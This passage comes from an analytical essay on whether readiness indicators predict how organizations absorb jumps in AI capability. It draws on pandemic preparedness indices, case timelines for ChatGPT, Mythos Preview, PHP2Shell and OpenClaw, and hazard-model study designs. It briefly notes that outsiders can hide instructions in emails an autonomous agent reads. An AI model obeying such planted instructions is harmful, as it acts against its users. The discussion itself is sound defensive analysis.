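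The scores did no better on early detection. Haider and colleagues used air travel from China to estimate each country's risk of importing the virus. With Nepal excluded as an outlier, this risk explained most of the variation in how soon countries found their first case, and the preparedness scores explained very little more.

Two assessments can therefore agree and both fail to predict the outcome. The same could easily happen with AI. Two consultants may give a bank the same maturity level only because they read the same policy documents.

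The verdict on the index changed as the pandemic went on. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, repeated the comparison for 20 European countries on four dates:

| Date | Correlation between score and COVID-19 deaths per person |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Better-prepared countries had more deaths than less-prepared ones in mid-2020 but fewer a year later, partly because the virus reached countries at different times. Of the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020, four (Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia) were among the five with the highest a year later. Goldschmidt compares them to castles that look strong because nobody has yet attacked them seriously, and accuses the early researchers of rushing to judgment.

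The later figures need the same caution as the early ones. With only 20 countries, a correlation of −0.55 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.14 to −0.80. The index also did no better than income per person, which anyone can look up, although it took more than two years to prepare. In July 2021 its correlation with excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) was −0.69, compared with −0.71 for income per person. A company that buys a maturity score should ask whether it predicts better than a simple measure, such as the company's number of staff.

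Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all the countries, higher index scores were associated with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the association was weak from 2022 onwards. When the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the early association also weakened, and in most years it was not significant in either group.

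The likely explanation is that richer countries had both higher scores (57.9 on average, against 47.4 for poorer ones) and fewer deaths. Combining the two groups produces a link between scores and deaths even if the score makes no difference within either group. The same problem arises with well-run firms, which both set patching targets and suffer fewer break-ins. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index works better as a marker of a country's general capacity than as a predictor among similar countries.

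I would not treat this as conclusive, because a real link will look weaker in smaller groups with a narrower range of scores.

The study also used the 2021 edition of the index, which was published during the pandemic, so the index scores are not strictly a forecast. Richer countries dominate the sample because the study needed complete monthly death records.

Two of the index's six categories did stand out in the 2021 data: countries that scored higher on early detection had fewer excess deaths, as did those that scored higher on "risk environment", which reflects the quality of government and public trust. The health system score mattered less than expected. If the finding carries over to AI, noticing a jump and having staff who trust their managers matter more to an organization than the size of its security department. But the six categories overlap, so their order of importance is uncertain.

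Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, tested preparedness scores within a single country by comparing two indices for American states with two measures of deaths in three periods of 2020. Only three of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant. Better-prepared states had more reported deaths in two of them, both from the spring, and fewer deaths in the third, from the summer. Boyce thinks the virus probably reached many of the better-prepared states first.

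Preparedness scores may predict outcomes better for familiar threats than for new ones. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, note that earlier studies had linked higher JEE scores to fewer deaths from communicable diseases. A later study of 96 countries, *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*, found the same contrast. Scores were linked to outcomes for other infectious diseases but had little predictive value for COVID-19. Wealth may explain some of this too. Still, an AI readiness score validated on routine incidents may not predict how well an organization handles a capability jump, because a jump is more like a new virus than a seasonal one.

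### The case for imperfect scores

In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) defend preparedness scores by pointing out that countries with strong health systems probably count their deaths more completely. Good preparation would then appear to go with more deaths even if it saved lives. The same bias is likely with AI, since a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

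Stoto and colleagues also object that a death toll as of a single date is too crude a measure of success, because it leaves out economic damage and differences between groups within a country. They cite Ledesma and colleagues (2023), who got a different result with better methods. That study used age-adjusted excess deaths over two full years and found that countries with higher index scores did have fewer deaths.

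These objections weaken the early studies considerably, but they are a weaker defense of the scores themselves. The comparison with income and the split by economic group in Jang and colleagues' study both used excess deaths, which avoid much of the reporting problem.

Defenders of the scores also argue that they measure what a country could do, which may differ from what its leaders actually do. The United States had the highest score in the world and many deaths. Vietnam scored a middling 49.1 and kept its daily cases mostly in single digits until April 2021, although by September it had more than 13,000 a day. Political leadership and public trust clearly mattered, and most of the indicators do not capture them. The equivalent in a company would be a chief executive who ignores a well-rehearsed plan because the new model is making money.

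Finally, Stoto and colleagues argue that these tools were designed to find gaps, not to predict outcomes, and that the capacities they cover are necessary for a good response but not sufficient. The JEE, for instance, was intended to help a country follow its own progress, but governments used it to rank countries. This is a fair defence of using the scores for improvement. But calling a capacity necessary is a claim about outcomes. If countries without it do just as well as countries with it, the gap was not worth filling, and only outcome data can show that.

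Stoto and colleagues quote critics including the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which wanted measurement to better reflect how systems operate under real stress. For AI, drills and timestamps already do this for some abilities. For example, a company that knows it took 25 minutes to halt its AI agent last month has little need for a questionnaire to rate that ability.

### What questionnaires remain good for

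*Organizational resilience in healthcare*, a review of resilience measures, distinguishes tools that guide improvement, tools that diagnose strengths and weaknesses, and tools that judge whether an organization has met its goals. The evidence from the pandemic is mostly against using such tools to judge organizations. Questionnaires can still help with improvement and diagnosis if somebody follows up on the answers.

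Questionnaires are especially good at revealing disagreement. Suppose a company asks ten people whether it could stop its AI assistant within an hour. All five managers answer yes, but only one of the five engineers does. An overall figure of 60% would hide this split, so it would be more useful to ask the four doubtful engineers what they know that the managers don't. "Don't know" is also a valuable answer, particularly from the person responsible for deciding whether to stop the assistant.

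An anonymous questionnaire can reveal, before an incident does, things that are hard to learn in any other way. For example, logs don't record whether junior staff feel free to report a strange output, or whether the legal department would insist on approving a shutdown. A questionnaire can also cover a control that the organization has never had to use.

Anyone who answers that the company can restrict its assistant quickly should also say when it last did so and how long that took. If nobody knows, the item should be rated "unknown" and tested in the next drill.

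An organization can repeat the questions every few months and after important model releases, as long as it keeps the wording the same and asks people in the same roles. It should interpret the trend carefully. Ratings may rise because staff have learned which answers their managers like. They may also fall after a drill in which the off switch failed, and the lower score is then more accurate.

Scores are least trustworthy when the people answering benefit from a high one. A supplier that wants a contract, or a manager whose bonus rises with the maturity level, has a strong incentive to answer generously, and the questions are loose enough to allow it. A customer choosing between two suppliers should therefore ignore their ratings and ask each for the dates of its last three urgent fixes.

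## Reconstructing how organizations responded to past jumps

Enough dates are public for an outsider to reconstruct what organizations did, and when, after a few past jumps in AI capability. The release of ChatGPT, the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, two flaws in the programming language PHP and the spread of an AI agent called OpenClaw all left organizations with rules or controls that no longer worked.

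### Working from public records

A researcher chooses one organization and one start date, preferably before reading how things turned out, and then collects documents from the time, such as status pages, changelogs, security advisories, staff memos and archived web pages. The researcher then assigns each dated event to one of the six stages of a response, from notice to verification. Interviews given months later can explain a delay, but they are poor evidence of when it began.

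If no document dates a stage, the entry should read "no public date", because readers of a table cannot tell a guess from a fact. Often the records at least limit when the stage could have happened. Suppose an archived copy of a university's website from 1 March has no rule on AI, and the next copy, from 20 April, has one. The rule appeared between those dates, so the latency should be given as a range 50 days wide.

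When a response takes hours, all times have to be in one time zone. It also helps to have two people reconstruct the same case separately, since they will often disagree about which announcement counts as the decision.

### ChatGPT, from November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone with a web browser. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January. Schools could no longer rely on the take-home essay as a control. Companies had confidentiality rules, but few had considered that staff might paste documents into a chatbot.

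Some school districts acted quickly. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on 12 December, 12 days after its release, and New York City confirmed a ban on 3 January, day 34. On 18 May, day 169, New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the ban and conceded that the early caution had overlooked how the tool could help pupils and teachers.

New York's ban covered only school devices and networks, so pupils could still use ChatGPT at home to write their essays. The city would look fast on a chart of response times, but take-home essays were no more reliable as a test of pupils' own work on day 34 than on day 1.

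Samsung's semiconductor division loosened its rules to let staff use ChatGPT from 11 March 2023. According to Korean press reports, staff pasted in confidential material three times within about 20 days, including program code and a meeting transcript. Samsung first capped the length of prompts, then banned such tools on company devices on 1 May, Bloomberg reported. The ban came 51 days after the division had allowed ChatGPT and 152 days after ChatGPT's release. The 51-day figure is fairer for these leaks, because they followed from the permission. Neither figure fully reflects the harm, since Samsung could not easily retrieve or delete material already on another company's servers.

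JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in February 2023 and in 2024 gave about 60,000 employees its own assistant, which used OpenAI's models. The restriction was a containment measure, and the lasting change took more than a year.

Universities are the only group in this case that researchers counted systematically. A UNESCO survey of more than 450 schools and universities, published in June 2023, found that fewer than 10% had formal rules or guidance on generative AI. *Waiting, Banning, and Embracing* (Xiao, Chen and Bao, 2023) found policies at fewer than a third of 500 top-ranked universities. About two-thirds of those policies accepted ChatGPT in teaching. *Generative AI tools and assessment* (Moorhouse, Yeo and Wan, 2023) found public guidelines at just under half of the 50 highest-ranked universities.

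The three results differ mostly because the samples differ. A famous university has more staff to write a policy and is more likely to publish it. In every sample, though, fewer than half of the universities had a rule when the researchers checked, so the median latency was longer than the time that had passed since the jump.

### Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The SANS Institute and its partners published an emergency briefing in mid-April, within about ten days of the announcement. GovTech's *New Report Details How Mythos AI Makes Cybersecurity Harder* reports that the briefing had 60 named contributors and that more than 250 heads of security were also involved. The security profession therefore made a first assessment very quickly, but there is little record of how soon individual organizations acted on it.

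The 1 May version of the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) includes a good readiness question, which asks for the fastest security-driven change the company has made to a live system in the last year and requires "a real example, not a policy statement". The paper also advises security chiefs to request staff and budget for reserve capacity, and to rehearse several serious incidents in the same week.

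The increase in flaws it warned of did happen. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by notable organizations in June and about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the monthly record from before the announcement. However, Empirical Security notes that published flaws were already increasing before AI.

#### Two weeks to fix, and 14% fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, gives more detail on the people who have to write the fixes. About 50 partners worked on their own software, and Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

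| Step | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

(The steps do not nest exactly. At some maintainers' request, Anthropic sent reports without checking them first, and the 530 include 175 that only the model had rated as serious.)

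Anthropic also reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, although only 75 of the 530 (14%) had a patch. Both figures can be right if the average covers only the flaws that maintainers had already fixed. The update does not explain how Anthropic calculated the average.

A rough model shows how far apart the two descriptions can be. Suppose the 530 reports went out steadily over the 45 days from the announcement to the update, and every open flaw has the same chance of being fixed on any given day. If the true average were 14 days, the expected share fixed by day 45 would be

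1 − (14/45) × (1 − e^(−45/14)) ≈ 0.70,

or about 370 flaws. To get 14% instead, the true average has to be about 144 days. And in that slower world, the few flaws already fixed by day 45 would have taken about 14 days on average, because only the quick ones had time to finish. An average of two weeks among the fixed flaws is therefore just what one would expect to see if a typical fix took months.

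The model is crude because some reports may have gone out before 7 April, and others may have come in a rush just before the count, making the maintainers look slower than they were. To measure their speed accurately, a researcher would need the report date of every flaw, including those still open, and the fix date of every flaw that has been fixed.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count. Most reports were still early in the 90 days that its disclosure policy allows. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches. The reason that matters for readiness is that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair flaws in their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. They did not have to wait for a volunteer in another organization to read a report,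 which suggests that handing flaws over to outside maintainers took much of the time.

#### VulnCheck's objections

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of the flaws it has reported. About five months into the project, Garrity checked this ledger for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Of 26,153 findings of all severities, the ledger listed 2,736 and marked 202 of those as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 as fixed.

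Garrity raises other objections. Among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's figure of 91.4% for findings that prove genuine, because more entries had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates (247) than fixed. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

The dates are the worst problem for a reconstruction. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, so the date listed for when an entry became public can be wrong. Latencies calculated from that column would partly measure Anthropic's record-keeping.

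The objections to the data are sound, but Garrity's headline figure of 0.8% fixed understates how well maintainers responded. It divides the fixes by all findings, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Of the 2,298 ledger entries that were either fixed or reported and awaiting a fix, 202 (9%) were fixed. That share can't be compared with the 14% from May, which covered only serious flaws.

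#### Six months later

By October, the organizations that install patches were responding in widely different ways. Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, interviewed consultants and security firms. Jason Lewkowicz of Accenture said about 80% of clients' interest was at first in patching faster, while about 80% was now in rethinking their whole approach. Kathryn Hall of Optiv saw momentum but large differences between organizations. Both companies sell help with this rethinking, and neither gave figures for how quickly any client had become safer.

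ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* quotes security vendors on which organizations would struggle. Daniel Bechenea of Pentest-Tools said it would be organizations without a list of their systems, a known owner for each, and a way to sort findings by evidence. His answer is plausible, and part of it could be checked in the autumn.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

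PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. Two flaws in it, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. They count as a capability jump because in 2026 researchers working with AI found a way to turn one of them into an attack. That flaw had been known in outline for two years and had seemed tolerable because nobody knew how to exploit it.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
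|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one flaw |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report it as a serious danger |
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identifiers begin to circulate online |
| 21 October, 13:40 | The PHP project releases fixed versions |
| 22 October, 00:30 | The Wikimedia Foundation marks its emergency maintenance complete |
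| 24 October | A researcher's decoy provides evidence of a successful attack |
| 25 October | Researchers find traces of a campaign that took over 25 servers |
| 23 November | SecurityWeek reports a related flaw that reopens the route of attack |

The release time comes from a European Union agency's statement in EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026), and Wikimedia's from EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026). Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) collects the statements about the attacks on decoys and the campaign.

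#### Two years without a decision

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the delay. Developers had several possible fixes in 2024, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking older software or requiring changes to many extensions written by other people. The security team made decisions by consensus but could not agree on a fix, and it feared releasing the wrong one. Work stopped and restarted over months. The foundation calls this "a structural failure" caused by both the decision process and a lack of people.

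The fix had top priority from 11 August and was released 71 days later. That seems reasonable for a change to the core of a language, but the full response, counted from 2024, took around two years, most of it in the decision stage. The foundation has since started letting the security team decide by majority. It also told users that a fix stuck on hard trade-offs would now reach its leaders much sooner (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

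AI also added to the team's workload. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

#### The leak and the early release

The foundation had planned to publish on 22 October and had given the patch to large distributors and hosting companies in advance. After the leak, it released the fixed versions a day early, less than 23 hours after the identifiers began to circulate. According to Greig, Calif also mistakenly published a video of a working attack.

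Chainguard, one of the companies that had the patch early, gave it to its customers before the agreed time on 21 October. Attackers could then study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, cited reports of attacks to defend the decision. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) disputes those reports. Amazon did record an attempt on 17 October, though it could not tell whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real system. Whoever was right, the early release shortened response latency for Chainguard's customers but increased the risk to other PHP users. Measuring each organization separately would miss that added risk.

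#### When the attacks began

The recorded date of the first attack varies by source. Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fix. A smaller network of decoys, described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), received its first suspicious request at 21:57 on 20 October, about 16 hours before the fix. A reconstruction should therefore date the first attack as "no later than 17 October".

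*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates mass activity to shortly after the release. By the next day, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had counted millions of exploitation attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful ones, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

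Some attacks succeeded. The security firm Dream traced a campaign, apparently Chinese and assisted by AI, that took control of 25 servers, some in a network linked to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 firewalls in four countries. The feared wave of mass break-ins did not come. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, attributes this to the coordinated patch release and to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

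#### Going offline

Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October while their owners patched them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took several systems down as a precaution until it could patch them safely, and some readers could not reach parts of Wikipedia (Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). Sites of the Finnish government and Edinburgh's city council went down the same day. Wikimedia's maintenance ended 10 hours and 50 minutes after the PHP release. There is no public record of when Wikimedia took its systems down or how long it spent deciding to do so.

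InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes other operators who spent the day on more basic questions: whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fixed package and how to tell whether it had installed. This fits Bechenea's warning about organizations that lack a list of their systems.

Many servers were also far behind on updates. Greig cites a scan that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses. Only 85,000 of them, under 2%, were running the latest releases available just before the emergency, and at least 758,000 were running versions the PHP project no longer supports. The low share somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some suppliers add security fixes to older versions without changing the version number. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

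Even organizations that finished responding in October had more to do a month later. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports a further flaw that can let an attacker run code by a related route. An organization that had recorded its response as verified on 22 October would have been right about the attack it tested, but would still have had to patch again.

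### OpenClaw, early 2026

OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, lets an existing AI model operate a person's computer, read their email and take instructions through chat apps. Steinberger first published it in November 2025 under another name. In late January 2026 it suddenly became popular, though no new model was driving its spread, and within days more than 100,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub.

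For an employer, the inadequate control was usually an assumption that staff would not give an unvetted autonomous agent access to their work accounts. Outsiders can also give such an agent instructions, for example by hiding them in an email it reads.

Wired reported in February how a few companies had responded. Jason Grad, who runs a start-up called Massive, warned its 20 employees on 26 January to keep the agent off company hardware, before any of them had installed it. At Valere, a software company, an employee recommended the agent in an internal chat on 29 January, and the president soon replied that it was banned. About a week later, Valere let its research team try the agent on an old computer and gave the team 60 days to find out whether it could be made safe. A Meta executive told staff to keep the agent off their work laptops or risk their jobs. In March, Bloomberg reported that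 Chinese authorities had told government agencies and state-run companies not to install the agent on office computers.

Massive and Valere banned the agent before assessing its risks, which was sensible because they lost little by banning a week-old tool. But Valere learned about the agent only because an enthusiastic employee mentioned it. If an employee had installed it quietly, the installation would not appear in that timeline, and none of these employers has published a check of whether its ban worked.

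### The four cases by stage

| Stage | New York schools, ChatGPT | Open-source maintainers, Mythos Preview | Wikimedia, PHP | Valere, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | 30 November 2022 | 7 April 2026 | 20 October 2026 (leak) | Late January 2026 |
| Notice | No public date | Differs by project | By 21 October | 29 January |
| Assess | No public date | No public date | No public date | From about 5 February |
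| Decide | No public date | No public date | No public date | Soon after 29 January |
| Contain | By 3 January 2023 | No public date | 21 October | Soon after 29 January |
| Change | 18 May 2023 (ban dropped) | 75 of 530 fixed by 22 May | 22 October | No public date |
| Verify | No public date | No public date | No public date | No public date |

Outsiders can usually date containment, because users notice when a service disappears, but they can rarely date a decision, and in these cases they cannot date verification. PHP lost two years in the decision stage, and outsiders know this only because the foundation chose to describe it.

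### Which indicators would have given warning

| Case | Indicator | What it could have revealed beforehand | How convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Policy revision latency | How long a school board or university takes to agree on any new rule | Plausible, but without figures from before 2022 |
| Mythos Preview | Spare capacity | Maintainers with no room for more reports | Fairly convincing, since maintainers themselves asked for fewer |
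| PHP, the language's developers | Age of the oldest serious problem without a decision | A fix stalled since 2024 | Convincing for PHP, untested elsewhere |
| PHP, website owners | Complete list of systems, and share on supported versions | Who would lose a day finding out what they ran | Fairly convincing, though based on scans and news reports |
| OpenClaw | Time to detect unapproved software | Whether an employer would see a new agent on a work laptop | Weak, based on a few companies' accounts |

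This section omits red-team turnaround because none of the cases includes the dates needed to judge it. Halt time matters in the PHP case only because a site that could go offline and return quickly could be cautious with less disruption.

Hindsight makes all of these indicators look better than they are, because it is easy to find a warning sign, such as the stalled fix at PHP, once the failure is known. Suppose a project has 40 known problems with no agreed fix, and one of them later becomes an emergency. An indicator that counted stalled fixes would have flagged the other 39 too. Nobody has counted how many old, undecided problems in other software never did any harm.

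Hindsight also distorts judgments of the response. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the reaction to the PHP flaws had been "mass hysteria". The people who took their sites down on 21 October did not know that the flaws would prove hard to exploit. They may have remembered July, when attackers were using a flaw in WordPress, a popular website program, roughly 90 minutes after the patch came out (UT Austin RSOC, *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, 2026). Since that was the latest comparable case, taking a site offline for a few hours was reasonable. Whittaker, who follows security professionally, admits to having expected mass break-ins too.

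The choice of cases introduces a different error, because these four are famous, and cases usually become famous when something went wrong or nearly did. An employer that already blocked unapproved software in January 2026, for example, had nothing to tell Wired about OpenClaw. Organizations that responded very badly are also missing, because they seldom publish a timeline. The PHP Foundation was open about the time it lost, so it looks worse than projects that lost just as much and didn't disclose it.

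A researcher can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which cases to include, such as every emergency patch for widely used web software in 2026, and then reconstructing every response, including the dull ones. That sample would include both the WordPress flaw, where attacks began 90 minutes after the patch, and the PHP flaws, where they began four days before it.

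## Testing whether an indicator predicts, and building a scorecard

Choosing cases in advance keeps a researcher from studying only the famous ones, but it does not show how ready each organization was beforehand. To test whether an indicator predicts anything, researchers have to record it before a capability jump and then compare it with how well each organization absorbed the jump.

### A study that could answer the question

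Researchers would recruit organizations between jumps and take their indicators from logs every quarter. A third party would hold the figures so that nobody could revise them after a bad result. The researchers would also define in writing what counts as a jump, when timing starts, and when data collection ends, perhaps 180 days later.

After the jump, they would record when each organization reached each of the six stages of its response, have an outsider check the new control, and calculate response latency and exposure for each affected system. Organizations that never finish or go out of business have to stay in the data.

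Researchers would then follow the same organizations through two more jumps, for three in total. They could fit a statistical model to the first two and use it to predict the third. Until they test it this way, they know only that the model fits past data. Its prediction should also be more accurate than one based only on staff numbers and security budget, since the best-known pandemic index was no better a predictor than income per person.

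An indicator can predict well and still not be worth improving. Meeting a patching target, for example, might predict how well a firm copes with a jump in AI capability only because well-run firms tend to meet it. An experiment could show whether improving an indicator helps. An insurer with 200 corporate clients could offer free shutdown drills to a random half this year and to the rest next year. If a jump came before the second group's drills, a large difference in how well the two groups coped would probably be due to the drills.

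Stoto and colleagues doubt that prediction is always the right test. They think it suits systems in which causes and effects are fairly stable, and they fear that focusing too much on it distracts people from studying in detail how a response works. The warning is fair, because no two jumps are alike and only a written account explained PHP's two lost years. Researchers should therefore collect such accounts as well, but a company that spends money to improve its score on an indicator still needs to know whether the indicator predicts anything.

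### The closest studies of AI

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this for AI. The closest is *Waiting, Banning, and Embracing* (Xiao, Chen and Bao, 2023), which looked for ChatGPT policies at 500 top-ranked universities. It took each university's traits from a ranking that predates ChatGPT and modelled the chance that the university would issue a policy on each day after ChatGPT's release. Universities with better academic reputations were more likely to issue one, as were those in English-speaking countries.

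So the order of events was right, and the study covered hundreds of organizations that faced the same jump. But it covered only one jump, and reputation is not an indicator of readiness. The outcome was a published document, which may not have made exams any harder to cheat in.

The study's median time to a policy, 113 days, is easy to misquote because it covers only the 126 universities with a known policy date. When data collection ended on day 153, the researchers had found no policy at 368 of the 500 universities, so the median for all 500 must be longer than 153 days.

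Other research measures indicators before the outcome, but the outcome is whether firms adopt AI, not whether they respond to it safely. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Hoffreumon et al., 2026) describes a French study in which firms' data security systems and computer training in 2018 predicted which of them would first adopt AI in 2020.

More often, researchers collect all their data at one point in time. Kroll (2026), a risk advisory firm, found that 89% of organizations with very low security maturity had had an AI incident in the previous two years, against 54% of those with very high maturity. The incidents came before the survey, so the maturity ratings could not have predicted them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) also reports a survey and measures no later outcome. *Ready for What?*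 (2026) warns that its readiness ratings are self-reported and come from a single point in time. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) describes its own maturity model as "parameterized rather than empirical" and recommends studies that follow organizations as they move up the levels.

A study of failures alone can't show whether an indicator predicts failure. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents and found that more than 93% lacked basics such as monitoring and a response plan. If organizations without incidents lack these basics just as often, their absence doesn't help predict which organizations will have an incident.

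### Hazard models

A hazard model estimates the chance that an event will happen in the next day or month, given that it has not happened yet. The name comes from studies of death and disease, but here the event is a safe response, so a high hazard is good.

For example, none of the universities issued a policy in the first month after ChatGPT's release. Nine did so in the second month, 28 in the third, 44 in the fourth and 41 in the fifth. Dividing each count by the number of universities still without a policy gives monthly hazards of about 2%, 6%, 10% and 10%. A university with no policy was therefore about five times as likely to issue one in the fourth month as in the second.

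The model then estimates how an organization's indicators raise or lower that chance:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁ × indicator + b₂ × size + b₃ × budget)

Here h(t) is an organization's hazard on day t, and h₀(t) is the hazard on that day for an organization whose indicator, size and budget are at their baseline values. Fitting the model to the data gives estimates of the b's. A one-unit rise in the indicator, with nothing else changed, multiplies the hazard by exp(b₁), the hazard ratio.

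Suppose the baseline hazard, meaning the daily chance that an unprotected firm becomes protected, is 2%, and firms with good drill results have a hazard ratio of 1.5, which raises their daily chance to 3%. After 30 days, about 55% of the baseline firms would still be unprotected, compared with about 40% of the firms with good drill results.

The model handles censored cases as the Kaplan–Meier estimate does. The usual version assumes that the ratio stays the same over time. That may be wrong for halt time, which should matter a great deal on the first day and hardly at all in the tenth week, so researchers should estimate the ratio separately for early and late periods.

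Xiao and colleagues used a model closely related to this one. They estimated that ten more points of academic reputation was associated with about 20% higher odds of issuing a policy on any given day. The approach is well established in software security, and *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies it to how long flaws remain in the core of the Linux operating system.

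### Size, exposure and reverse causation

Large organizations differ from small ones on many measures, so slow patching could go with more AI trouble only because both go with size. In Chainguard's survey of 1,300 security leaders, which Poireault reports, 66% of those at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more admitted leaving serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with under $250 million. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) estimates that a public company with ten times as many employees as another is roughly 3.5 to 5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT.

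That is why the formula includes size. Budget is harder to adjust for, because spending may be how an organization becomes ready. If a company can halt its agent at 3 a.m. because it pays for a night shift, adjusting for budget removes part of the effect under study. Researchers should report the result with and without the adjustment.

Spending is also a poor substitute for readiness. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches from 2005 to 2013. More security tools did not by themselves reduce breaches. The tools helped, after some time, in hospitals that seemed to have built them into daily work rather than adopted them mostly for show. The researchers could not observe this difference and inferred it partly from the breaches themselves, so the explanation is plausible but needs a test on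 hospitals outside the study.

Organizations also differ in how much a jump affects them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that raw incident counts can make AI look more dangerous when it is only more common. Similarly, a firm with 50 AI systems will probably have more incidents than a firm with two, however well it runs them. Dividing exposure by the number of affected systems corrects for much of this difference. Timing responses under one protocol also avoids relying on incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) considers those reports hard to compare because their definitions vary so much.

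Testing an indicator is also harder because organizations facing the same jump do not respond independently. They may wait for the same patch or copy the same neighbour. By May 2023, five of the six Hong Kong universities in the ranking and 18 of the 26 Australian ones had a ChatGPT policy, but fewer than 10% did in Germany, Japan and France. A sample of 500 universities that cluster like this provides less information than 500 independent ones would.

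Finally, an organization may prepare because it has already had trouble. In Chainguard's survey, 40% of security leaders had hired more security staff in response to their difficulties with patching. A researcher who studied these companies afterwards might find the biggest teams at those with the worst records and wrongly conclude that adding staff does harm. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* describes a five-year study of 2,386 American hospitals, in which investments made before a breach were associated with lower failure rates than investments made in reaction to one. A study of AI readiness should likewise record when each improvement was made and what had gone wrong in the year before it.

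### How many organizations a study needs

To detect a correlation of 0.3 between an indicator and response latency, a study needs about 85 independent organizations. For a correlation of 0.5, about 29 are enough. Both figures assume the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which means that a study would detect a real correlation of that size four times out of five. They come from the formula

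n ≈ 3 + (2.8 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

For r = 0.3, z is about 0.31, which gives a sample size of 85. A correlation of 0.3 is modest, since the indicator then accounts for only 9% of the variation in latency.

The word "independent" makes this more expensive. Suppose 20 of the organizations buy from each supplier, customers of the same supplier have latencies that correlate at 0.1, and the indicator also depends on the supplier. The study then needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many organizations, or about 250. (The multiplier is smaller if the indicator varies among one supplier's customers.)

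The statistical power of a hazard model depends on how many organizations complete their response. If the hazard is 1.35 times as high for each standard deviation of improvement in the indicator, detecting the effect takes about 87 completed responses. If only 26% of organizations finish before the cut-off, as with the universities, the study has to start with about 330.

Following 85 organizations through three jumps would produce 255 responses, but only three jumps to generalize from. If all three concerned computer security, the results would not show whether the indicator works for a model that imitates voices.

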